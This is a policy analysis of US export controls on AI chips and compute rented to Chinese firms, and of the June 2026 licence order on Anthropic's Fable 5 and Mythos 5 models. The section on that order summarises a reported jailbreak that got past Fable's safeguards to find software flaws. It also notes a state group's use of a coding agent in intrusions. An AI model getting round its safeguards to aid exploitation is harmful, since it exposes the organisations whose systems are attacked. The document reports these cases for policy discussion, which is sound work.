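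- The recipient screens its own customers well enough to prevent forbidden remote use.
- The applicant identifies any intended remote customers from China, Russia and six other jurisdictions.
- A recipient that rents out computing power doesn't pass model weights to anyone outside the licence, or give forbidden users remote access to models trained on the chips.
- The applicant describes the recipient's physical security.
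- The independent US laboratory confirms the chip's specifications.

The 50% limit compares identical chips, so it works as a cap on units. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000. Unlike the fixed country caps in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, this cap rises with every US sale. Counting from the first US sale also favours older chips, which have had more time to accumulate sales.

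Several conditions depend on what the Chinese recipient tells the applicant, and some recipients suggested changes to the wording. Nvidia's top lawyer told a congressional committee that Commerce had shared its proposed conditions with the company in early 2026. Nvidia then obtained edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and he presented the Chinese companies' position to US officials on a call. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether Commerce adopted any of the edits. Commerce replied that agencies routinely discuss conditions with licence applicants, but these edits came from the companies that the conditions were meant to constrain. The same article cites a Reuters report of H200 purchases in October 2026 by a blacklisted Chinese university that works closely with the country's armed forces.

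### Where the chips and the money went

On 19 November 2026 the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee used his powers under the 2018 act to publish the normally confidential licensing records for these chips. Companies had sought permission to send China 3.4 million chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,000 of them, or 26%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Tencent (150,000 chips), Baidu (43,000) and the carmaker BYD (4,000) got everything they asked for, while Alibaba got 75,000 of about 950,000.

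These four companies account for 31% of the approved chips, and all of them are now on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies. Critics of the administration emphasized this, but Business Today points out that only Tencent was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon added the other three in February, quickly withdrew them, and did not relist them until June.

Far fewer chips arrived. In late February 2026 a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer,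 the first sizeable deliveries. By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, and another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, citing two unnamed people).

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter to 25 October 2026, a figure that covers the whole Hopper generation, not just the H200. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, announced that the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

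The sales figures give only a rough estimate of the duty. At the full 25% rate, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales is $600 million. Sales in the previous quarter were below 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so they add less than $250 million. But the duty is due when a chip enters the United States, even if no customer ever receives it. Most of the Hong Kong stockpile must be missing from Nvidia's reported sales, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each. If all 600,000 chips came through the United States as the rule requires, and Nvidia declared them at an assumed $20,000 each, the duty on them would be $3 billion.

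We can learn little from the episode about how Chinese buyers respond to a charge, because Beijing's import approvals, rather than price, limited sales. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, so plenty of buyers would have paid an extra 25%.

There is also no good evidence that the prospect of revenue corrupted licensing, though the suspicion is reasonable. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia's lobbying and the trade negotiations with Beijing could explain that pressure just as well. If the department had mainly wanted money, it would probably have approved more than a quarter of the chips.

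### When a charge beats a cap

The two January measures combined a charge (the import duty) with a cap (the 50% limit in the Bureau's rule). Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) explains when each is better. If a government knew exactly how much buyers would pay, it could reach the same level of sales with either one. The choice matters because the government has to set the charge or cap before it knows the demand. If demand then differs from what it expected, a cap lets the price change but not the number of chips sold, while a charge lets the number change.

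Suppose the government sets both at the level that looks best on average. Let b be the slope of sellers' marginal benefit, or how fast the gain from one more chip falls as sales grow. Let d be the slope of marginal harm, or how fast the harm from one more chip rises. The spread of uncertain demand, s, is its standard deviation. The expected advantage of the charge over the cap is then

s² × (b − d) / (2b²).

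Suppose b = 1, s = 20 and demand turns out 20 higher than expected. A cap keeps sales the same. Under a charge, sellers sell 20 more chips, at which point the gain from one more chip has fallen back to the level of the charge. The first of these chips is worth 20 more than the charge and the last is worth no more than the charge, so together they bring an extra benefit, above the charge, of ½ × 20 × 20 = 200.

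The harm from the additional chips also rises above the charge. If d = 0.5, the harm from the last chip exceeds the charge by 10, and the total excess is ½ × 20 × 10 = 100. The charge does better than the cap by 100. If d = 3, the harm from the last chip exceeds the charge by 60, the total excess is 600, and the charge does worse than the cap by 400. A fall in demand of 20 gives the same results, because the charge then cuts sales when a cap would not.

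A frontier training cluster looks more like d = 3. A few thousand chips can't train a leading model, but at some larger number training one becomes possible, and harm rises steeply around that point. A government that fears the result should care more about staying below the threshold than about sellers' lost profits, so it should use a cap. Scattered use looks more like d = 0.5. When thousands of companies run customer-service models, each additional chip adds about as much electricity use and risk of misuse as the one before it. A charge lets these companies expand when computing is especially valuable, and their expansion does society little extra harm.

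However, the cap should apply to the number of chips that one developer can use together, because the danger comes from that number. The January rule's 50% limit covers total exports instead. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* compares a cluster of 10,000 H200s with the ones behind the GPT-4 generation of models, and says US laboratories now run systems of more than 100,000 chips. The 150,000 chips that Commerce approved for Tencent would be enough for a cluster of that size, even with total exports well under the cap.

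Weitzman's formula also assumes that surprises in demand are uncorrelated with surprises in harm. I doubt this holds for AI. A discovery that makes computing power more useful would lead developers to buy more chips and also make each chip more dangerous, so the charge would let in extra chips just when they do more harm. The correction subtracts the covariance of the two surprises, divided by b, from the charge's advantage. If demand has a standard deviation of 20, harm has a standard deviation of 10, and their correlation is 0.5, the covariance is 0.5 × 20 × 10 = 100, which is enough to cancel the charge's whole advantage in the first example.

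### Taxes on computing

Governments could also charge companies for the computing they do at home. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) reviews several ways to do this. The proposals are meant to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete, not to prevent dangerous models, which affects how well they would suit other purposes.

Bornstein and Bedi cite a proposal by Hebous and Vernon-Lin (2024) to tax data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A cluster of 20,000 H100s that draws 25 megawatts all year uses 219 million kilowatt-hours, so it would owe about $11.4 million. The chips alone cost about $600 million at Bornstein and Bedi's price of $30,000 each. An annual tax equal to about 2% of that might encourage better cooling, but it wouldn't stop anyone who could afford the cluster from training a frontier model. Bornstein and Bedi object that the tax would charge data centres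 on clean power the same rate as the rest and would push companies to relocate.

Korinek and Lockwood (2025) suggest a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell to users. Companies already bill for this text by the token, a word or part of a word, which would make the tax easier to collect. But it would not cover training or anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own chips.

Bornstein and Bedi also describe a deposit modelled on bottle deposits. A developer would pay before training and get the money back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set period. This is the idea most closely tied to safety, because the cost depends on what the model does rather than on how much computing went into it. Someone would have to decide what counts as a safety problem, and the deposit would have to be large enough to matter to a company that spends billions on chips.

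### Tradable permits

Bornstein and Bedi's own proposal is a market in permits for inference. Each year a governing body would give every large AI company free allowances, measured in units of power. Companies with allowances left over could save them or sell them, and those that exceeded their allowances would face heavy penalties. The formula for a company's allowances is

A = O × B × C.

O is the number of operations the company runs, B is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and C is an adjustment factor, which can be 1. If the company's own computers need E units of power per operation, its allowances cover A/E operations.

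Suppose two companies each run 100 operations, in some large unit, and the benchmark is 1 unit of power per operation. Both receive 100 allowances. A company that needs only 0.8 units per operation can run 125 operations, or run 100 and sell its spare allowances. A company that needs 1.25 can run only 80 unless it buys more. This rewards efficiency, but it is closer to an efficiency standard than to a cap on computing, because if both companies double their operations, their allowances double too. Bornstein and Bedi chose this design so that companies wouldn't have to turn customers away or move abroad.

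They support the proposal with a model in which a company chooses its number of operations, x, to maximise

−x^(−k) − ax.

The first term is the model's error, which shrinks as the company uses more computing, at a rate set by k. The second is the cost of computing, where a is the cost per operation. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If permits trade at a price p per operation, the company must either buy a permit for each operation or use one it could have sold. This raises the cost of an operation from a to a + p, and the best choice becomes (k/(a + p))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company runs 10 operations without permits. A permit price of 0.01 cuts that to about 7.1.

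Bornstein and Bedi conclude that their system provably reduces computing. Their algebra is right, but they take the permit price as given, and in a real market the price depends on how many permits there are. Suppose every company is identical and gets enough permits for 10 operations. At a price of 0.01, each company wants to run 7.1 operations and sell the permits for the other 2.9, but nobody wants to buy them. The price falls to zero and every company goes back to running 10. To bring use down to 7.1, the governing body would have to issue each company permits for only 7.1 operations.

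The model also assumes that a company's allowances are fixed, although under the proposal they grow with its use. When C = 1, an extra operation uses up a permit worth p but earns new allowances worth p × B/E. For a company at the benchmark, the two cancel out, so it has no reason under the permit system to run fewer operations. A company that needs only 80% of the benchmark power earns 1.25p for every p it uses up, so it gains permit value by doing more computing. Basing allowances on average use over two years, as the EU does with emissions, would delay this effect but not remove it. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve. That would reduce the power per operation, but the number of operations could still grow.

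The scheme excludes training because Bornstein and Bedi think a cap on it would be too harsh on research. It therefore leaves out the large training clusters for which Weitzman's result supports a cap. The boundary between training and inference would also be hard to police, since both use the same chips and developers run inference during training to generate practice answers. Small companies might also gain less than Bornstein and Bedi promise. Only companies above a certain level of computing would receive allowances, so a university or start-up below that level would have none to sell.

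Even a strict permit system would limit computing more than capability, because developers would look for ways to do more with each operation. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this and cite DeepSeek as an example of a developer becoming more efficient when computing is scarce. Greater efficiency would help limit electricity use, but it is a problem for a government worried about dangerous models, because better algorithms reduce the hardware that such a model needs.

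Trading creates a further difficulty for that government, because the richest developer could buy everyone else's permits and build a larger cluster than before, while total use stayed within the cap. To prevent this, the government would also have to limit how much computing any one developer could hold. With carbon emissions it hardly matters who buys the permits, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from.

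## Can rented computing power be licensed?

A Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm WilmerHale).

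The chip controls limited who could own the hardware. Since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even for use elsewhere. The Bureau restated this requirement in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026). An exporter therefore needed a licence to supply a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without one and rent them to Chinese customers.

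In *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Meta's data centres worldwide had about the same capacity at the start of 2024.

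In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned suppliers about cloud companies that train AI models for Chinese customers, because the models could be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). The warning made some rentals riskier, but most still needed no licence.

### The November 2026 rule

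On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released an interim final rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", which took effect three days later. A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to certain data centres abroad. The requirement applies if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of all the chips added together. A subsidiary in Singapore counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

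The rule regulates rentals by controlling the hardware. Before delivery, the exporter has to consider how the data centre will use the chips. After delivery, the obligation passes to whoever has them. If a data centre in Thailand starts renting a large cluster to a Chinese company, the Bureau treats the change of use as a transfer within Thailand, and the operator needs permission. This applies to chips already installed (National Law Review, 2026), even if the operator had no part in importing them (WilmerHale). The Bureau's earlier guidance, from May 2026, was more lenient and did not require legitimate data centres to stop using the chips they had, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

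Operators that already provide this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Reviewers consider these applications case by case, whereas most direct sales of the same chips to China face a presumption of denial. So a Chinese company has a better chance of being allowed to rent a cluster than to buy one.

The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading one customer's chips over several of its buildings. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes linked data centers as separate sites connected to operate as a single pooled resource. The rule also covers indirect customers, so if a Japanese firm rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, the Chinese company counts as the user.

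Suppliers have to find out what checks a foreign data centre makes on its customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. If a customer can't or won't provide the information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless it resolves the doubt.

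The Bureau also announced a broad reading of the 2023 control on Chinese-headquartered companies. On this reading, a supplier has always needed a licence to export chips on behalf of a Chinese company, including one that rents more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. A rental can meet one test and not the other. A Chinese customer that rents 700 H100s in a data centre with 1,200 is below the new threshold, but the 2023 control applies because the customer rents 58% of the computing power. A Chinese customer that rents 1,000 H100s in a data centre with 10,000 exceeds the new threshold but rents only 10% of the computing power.

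The only exclusion is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content in online shops and social media. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must file a report. Even this exclusion is uncertain. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the regulation exempts operators serving such systems, but that the rule's introduction requires them to have a licence after 90 days.

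### How much computing is 12 million TPP?

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips.

A customer can use 757 H100s without a licence, and the 758th takes it just over the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a rounder figure of about 750. Newer chips reach the threshold sooner:

| Chip | TPP | Most chips without a licence |
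|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757 |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* cites a figure of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, which implies a total processing performance (TPP) of about 36,000 per chip.

To estimate what such a cluster could train in a month, assume that it works with 16-bit numbers and achieves 40% of its peak speed. For the H100s or GB200s, the peak is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second. A 30-day month has 2,592,000 seconds, so the cluster performs

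750,000 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 7.8 × 10²³ operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (a number in the model's weights) for each token of training text. A month would therefore be enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters on 1.6 trillion tokens, which takes about two and a half times the computing used for GPT-3 in 2020. Training GPT-4, which took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would take over two years. The 200 GB300s would do only about two-thirds as much computing as the other clusters, because their high TPP comes from their speed at 4-bit operations, which this kind of training doesn't use.

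More worryingly, a customer with 757 chips could repeat the training run of DeepSeek's V3 in just over five months without a licence. DeepSeek reported that the run took about 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, and 757 chips provide 545,000 chip-hours a month. The threshold prevents a Chinese company from renting a frontier-scale cluster in one place, but it still allows serious model development.

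The threshold is still less than half the small-order limit in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* gives as 26.9 million TPP. However, the old limit applied to what a customer bought in a year, while the new one applies to what Chinese companies can use at a data centre.

TPP measures computing speed, not total computation. A company that rents 700 H100s all year uses 6.1 million chip-hours and stays below the threshold, but one that rents 1,000 for a single day uses 24,000 chip-hours and exceeds it. Law firms also differ in how they describe the counting. WilmerHale's description suggests that the Bureau adds up the access of all Chinese customers at a data centre, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group separately. If WilmerHale's reading is right, an operator would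 need a licence to serve two unrelated Chinese companies renting 400 H100s each at the same data centre.

### Ways around the threshold

A Chinese company could rent from several unrelated providers. Five could supply 3,785 H100s, about enough to train DeepSeek-V3 in a month if the chips were in one cluster. Training across distant sites is harder because the chips constantly exchange results and connections between sites are slow. If the customer managed it, the sites would arguably become "linked", but each operator would see only its own part of the work. Inference is much easier to split because separate copies of a model can answer different users without exchanging anything. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use.

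Resellers create a different problem because the building's owner may not know who uses the chips. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by the Malaysian group YTL. Speedmatrix's parent company, Megaspeed, denies breaking US rules. In The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the analyst Royce Tan says operators that provide only the building and power may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing. The November rule makes it risky not to ask who the user is, but a false answer from a reseller could still be hard to detect.

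The rule also seems to leave out data centres in the United States. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) quotes the Bureau as requiring licences for exports and transfers to "overseas data centers". A chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas never leaves the country, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent it there. It is odd that the same rental needs a licence in London but not in Texas, though an American operator can at least cut the customer off more easily if the government asks.

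Chips from outside the US supply chain are a smaller gap for now, because Chinese factories produce too few for many to go abroad. The rule still applies to Nvidia's chips after a foreign company builds them into a server, and the Bureau has warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating US export rules. But the United States can't cut off a Huawei-equipped data centre by withholding Nvidia chips, and the rule gives Chinese cloud companies a reason to build such data centres abroad once they can get enough chips.

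Honest operators bear much of the cost. Katten recommends that they screen customers and their owners, ask what the computing is for, ban resale in their contracts, reserve the right to audit and suspend customers, and track each customer group's use across linked sites. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 757 H100s pays about $13.3 million a year. If compliance cost $1 million, it would take 7.5% of that revenue from an operator with one such customer, but a large cloud company could spread the cost over hundreds of customers. Some small operators will probably refuse all Chinese customers, including those that need no licence.

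### Does US law cover a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau power over items, meaning goods, software and technology that move between countries, or that change hands or are put to a new use abroad. Renting out computing power moves none of these to the customer. Whether the Bureau can require a licence for the rental depends on how closely the requirement is tied to the chip.

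For a new shipment, the Bureau has a good case, because export rules have long made licences depend on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is harder to argue that an operator "transfers" a chip when the chip stays in the same rack and only the customer changes, though the Bureau can say that the chip's use has changed. The argument is weakest for an operator that was already serving a Chinese company on 19 November and continues to do so, because it has neither imported a chip nor changed a chip's use. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the 90-day licences are supposed to lift.

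The Bureau's position is more awkward because it had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 act to foreign adversaries' use of American technology through cloud services. WilmerHale's lawyers infer from this support that the Bureau thought it needed new authority. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it has not become law.

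This evidence is not conclusive, because agencies sometimes seek a statute to remove doubt or get stronger penalties, and Congress may pass one to confirm a power that already exists. The bill would also cover the rental itself, while the November rule covers it only through the hardware. Still, the Bureau's support for the bill, together with the 2009 advice, would help anyone who challenged the rule. The remote-access provisions that congressional leaders have agreed to put in the annual defence bill could settle part of the dispute.

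A court might not decide the question soon. The 2018 act exempts the Bureau's export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, and few data-centre companies would want to sue the government that controls their supply of chips. The Vanguard USA reports that operators which miss the 90-day deadline face future export restrictions. That threat may be enough to make a company that plans to expand with Nvidia chips comply, whether or not the United States could punish it for the rental.

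### The 2024 proposal for identity checks

The Commerce Department had proposed a different approach in January 2024. Its draft rule would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted particular customers or countries.

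The 2024 draft rule was designed to collect information first and left most customers free to rent as much as they liked. It covered American providers and their resellers, so it would not have covered a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. The November rule covers that company but apparently not a data centre in Texas, so each rule covers providers that the other misses. The draft also had a firmer legal basis for regulating a service, because it relied on emergency powers over transactions instead of the power to control exports. President Trump revoked the order behind the draft's AI reporting requirement in January 2025.

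Identity checks alone would miss a Chinese company that rents through an honest-looking intermediary. The November rule deals with this by requiring suppliers to ask about ownership and by counting the company that ultimately benefits.

### Reactions in Malaysia, China and Washington

Malaysia has the most to lose among the host countries. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (The Straits Times, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). Investors reacted immediately to the U.S. chip rule, and shares in one company, MN Holdings, fell by as much as 19% during trading on 17 November (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

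Malaysia's government chose to cooperate. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told operators to follow the US rules but also asked Washington to clarify how the rules apply to services for third parties. His ministry didn't yet know which Chinese customers the data centres had. Operators had never had to disclose this, and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Malaysia now plans a law requiring data centres to report their electricity use and the controlled chips they import.

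American cloud companies could also lose Chinese customers, because the data-centre control has no exemption for US-headquartered operators. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it would need a licence to rent a large cluster of them to ByteDance.

The Chinese foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But two days after the announcement, President Xi warmly welcomed President Trump in Shenzhen (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*), and China's published account of their talks the next day didn't mention chips. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued that restricting rare-earth exports again would wreck the trade truce, which gave Beijing good reason not to do it (NDTV, *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To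 Contain Chip War*).

The Bureau's announcement described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that US agencies disagreed about issuing it. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the scandal around Jensen Huang. Disagreement between agencies could affect enforcement, because the Bureau still runs the licensing system and case-by-case review gives officials a lot of discretion.

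### Control after the contract starts

Renting lets a regulator limit how much computing a customer uses over time. The operator already meters chip-hours to bill its customers, so a licence could allow a Chinese company 720,000 chip-hours a year. That is enough to run 1,000 H100s for a month or 82 all year, and is only about a quarter of the computing that DeepSeek-V3 needed. A licence to sell 1,000 chips can't set such a limit in practice, since the buyer can run them day and night for years. The November threshold doesn't limit hours either, because it is based on the number of chips available to a customer.

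The Bureau can also attach conditions to a licence and check them during the rental. It could require monthly usage reports, ban resale or make renewal depend on an audit. Metering can show an operator how many chips a customer uses and how much power they draw. But the operator may not be able to tell whether the chips are recommending videos or training a chatbot, and the recommender exclusion depends on that distinction.

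If the customer breaks the conditions, the operator can stop the service and rent the chips to someone else, so enforcement doesn't waste the hardware. But the operator loses revenue unless it finds a new customer quickly, which gives it a reason to overlook violations. And once the customer has trained a model and downloaded its weights, cutting off access can't stop the customer from running the model on chips elsewhere.

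## Can a government license access to a running AI model?

People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so the developer can cut them off completely. In June 2026 the US government used this to restrict foreign access to two models from the developer Anthropic. It required a licence before any foreigner could use them, which shut both down worldwide the same day. Americans also lost access, although the order applied only to foreigners. The government dropped the requirement 18 days later. The order showed that a government can stop access to a hosted model within hours, but its legal basis was doubtful. Members of Congress have since proposed several laws that would give the government clearer authority to do this.

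### The June 2026 letters

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic at first gave it only to partners that protect important systems. Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could receive either model. The requirement covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept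 its other models available.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It said a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found one that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. If so, the public might have been able to use Fable to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few simple vulnerabilities that experts already knew about. Other public models could find them without a jailbreak, and Anthropic said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally capable. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued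 that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers could hardly release anything new.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a strong point, and government testers could have checked it quickly. But a weak demonstration doesn't prove that experts couldn't do more with the technique, and Anthropic had a lot of money at stake. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence, so it is hard to tell whether they knew of something worse.

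On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence. More than 100 US institutions were on the list, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, but Lutnick did not mention Fable. On 30 June he lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

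In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for these and future models, according to a New York Times article carried by Deccan Herald. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The commitments went well beyond fixing one jailbreak, because they gave the government some influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built.

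### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government never ordered a general shutdown. The shutdown followed from the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. The letter treated the models as controlled items and each use as a release. If an Indian engineer in San Francisco typed a question into Fable, Anthropic would be exporting to India.

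Blocking foreign internet addresses would therefore not have been enough. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship and often their immigration status, since export rules treat permanent residents like citizens. Business customers would have had to check their own staff. Suppose 5% of the people who work for American companies are foreign persons under the rules. The chance that a team of 50 includes at least one is

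1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Most teams of that size would have had to exclude a colleague or stop using the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check users' nationality.

With more time, Anthropic could probably have built such checks, similar to those in the 2024 draft rule for cloud companies. Americans lost access largely because the order took effect immediately.

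### Is using a model an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown sets out the government's two legal grounds in an analysis published on Mondaq. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

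Both grounds depend on treating the model as an item under export law. The Diffusion Rule had covered certain model weights, but the department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology. The law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. The plans for a jet engine fit this definition because a manufacturer needs them to build the engine. The department's letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was necessary to develop, produce or use.

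Treating access as an export was an even bigger change. A user who sends a question to a hosted model gets an answer back, but no weights or source code. The Bureau's 2009 advice on remote computing, and further opinions from 2011 and 2014, had left such use outside export control if the provider transferred no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote. With a hosted model, the government also has no shipment to license. The November rule on rented computing partly avoids this problem because it regulates the supply of chips.

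The worry about foreign intelligence services was reasonable. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about thirty organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. But the military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, and the June order also applied to people elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown calls that use of the regulation unprecedented.

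Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its statutory authority. Commerce lifted the order within weeks, so the court may never rule on that argument. The government could then claim the same authority again, and the next developer would have no ruling to rely on.

Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method, in which the Bureau would identify the technical features that make a model worrying and publish a control in a temporary category of the export list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a licence. But this would not settle whether access to a model is an export.

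### Voluntary review and the release of GPT-5.6

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, President Trump signed a gentler policy, an executive order that created a voluntary process for reviewing advanced models. It asked companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

OpenAI went through an early version of this process with GPT-5.6. It previewed the model's abilities to the government. At the government's request, it then released the model on 26 June to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks, and said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

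A staged release lets the first users repair flaws in their software before attackers get the model, and nobody loses a tool they already rely on. OpenAI's objection still has some merit, because companies on the list get a head start over competitors that aren't, and small or foreign companies are unlikely to be near the top. If officials approve the list without published criteria, a rejected company can't easily tell whether it was left off for security or political reasons.

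It is also debatable how voluntary the process was. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after a letter from the Commerce Department had led its main rival, Anthropic, to switch off its best models. In the same month, the administration pressed Meta, the only major US developer that had not agreed to share models for review, to start doing so. Companies could refuse, but after the Anthropic order they had reason to think they might receive a similar one.

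Formal rules took longer. By late July the White House had sent draft standards to leading developers but had not published them (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration was also considering an independent regulator modelled on the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. In September six technology executives signed an accord with Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, including internal and external auditors (AP, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). By early December the White House had given developers until the end of the year to hire external auditors.

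### The bills that would create a licensing power

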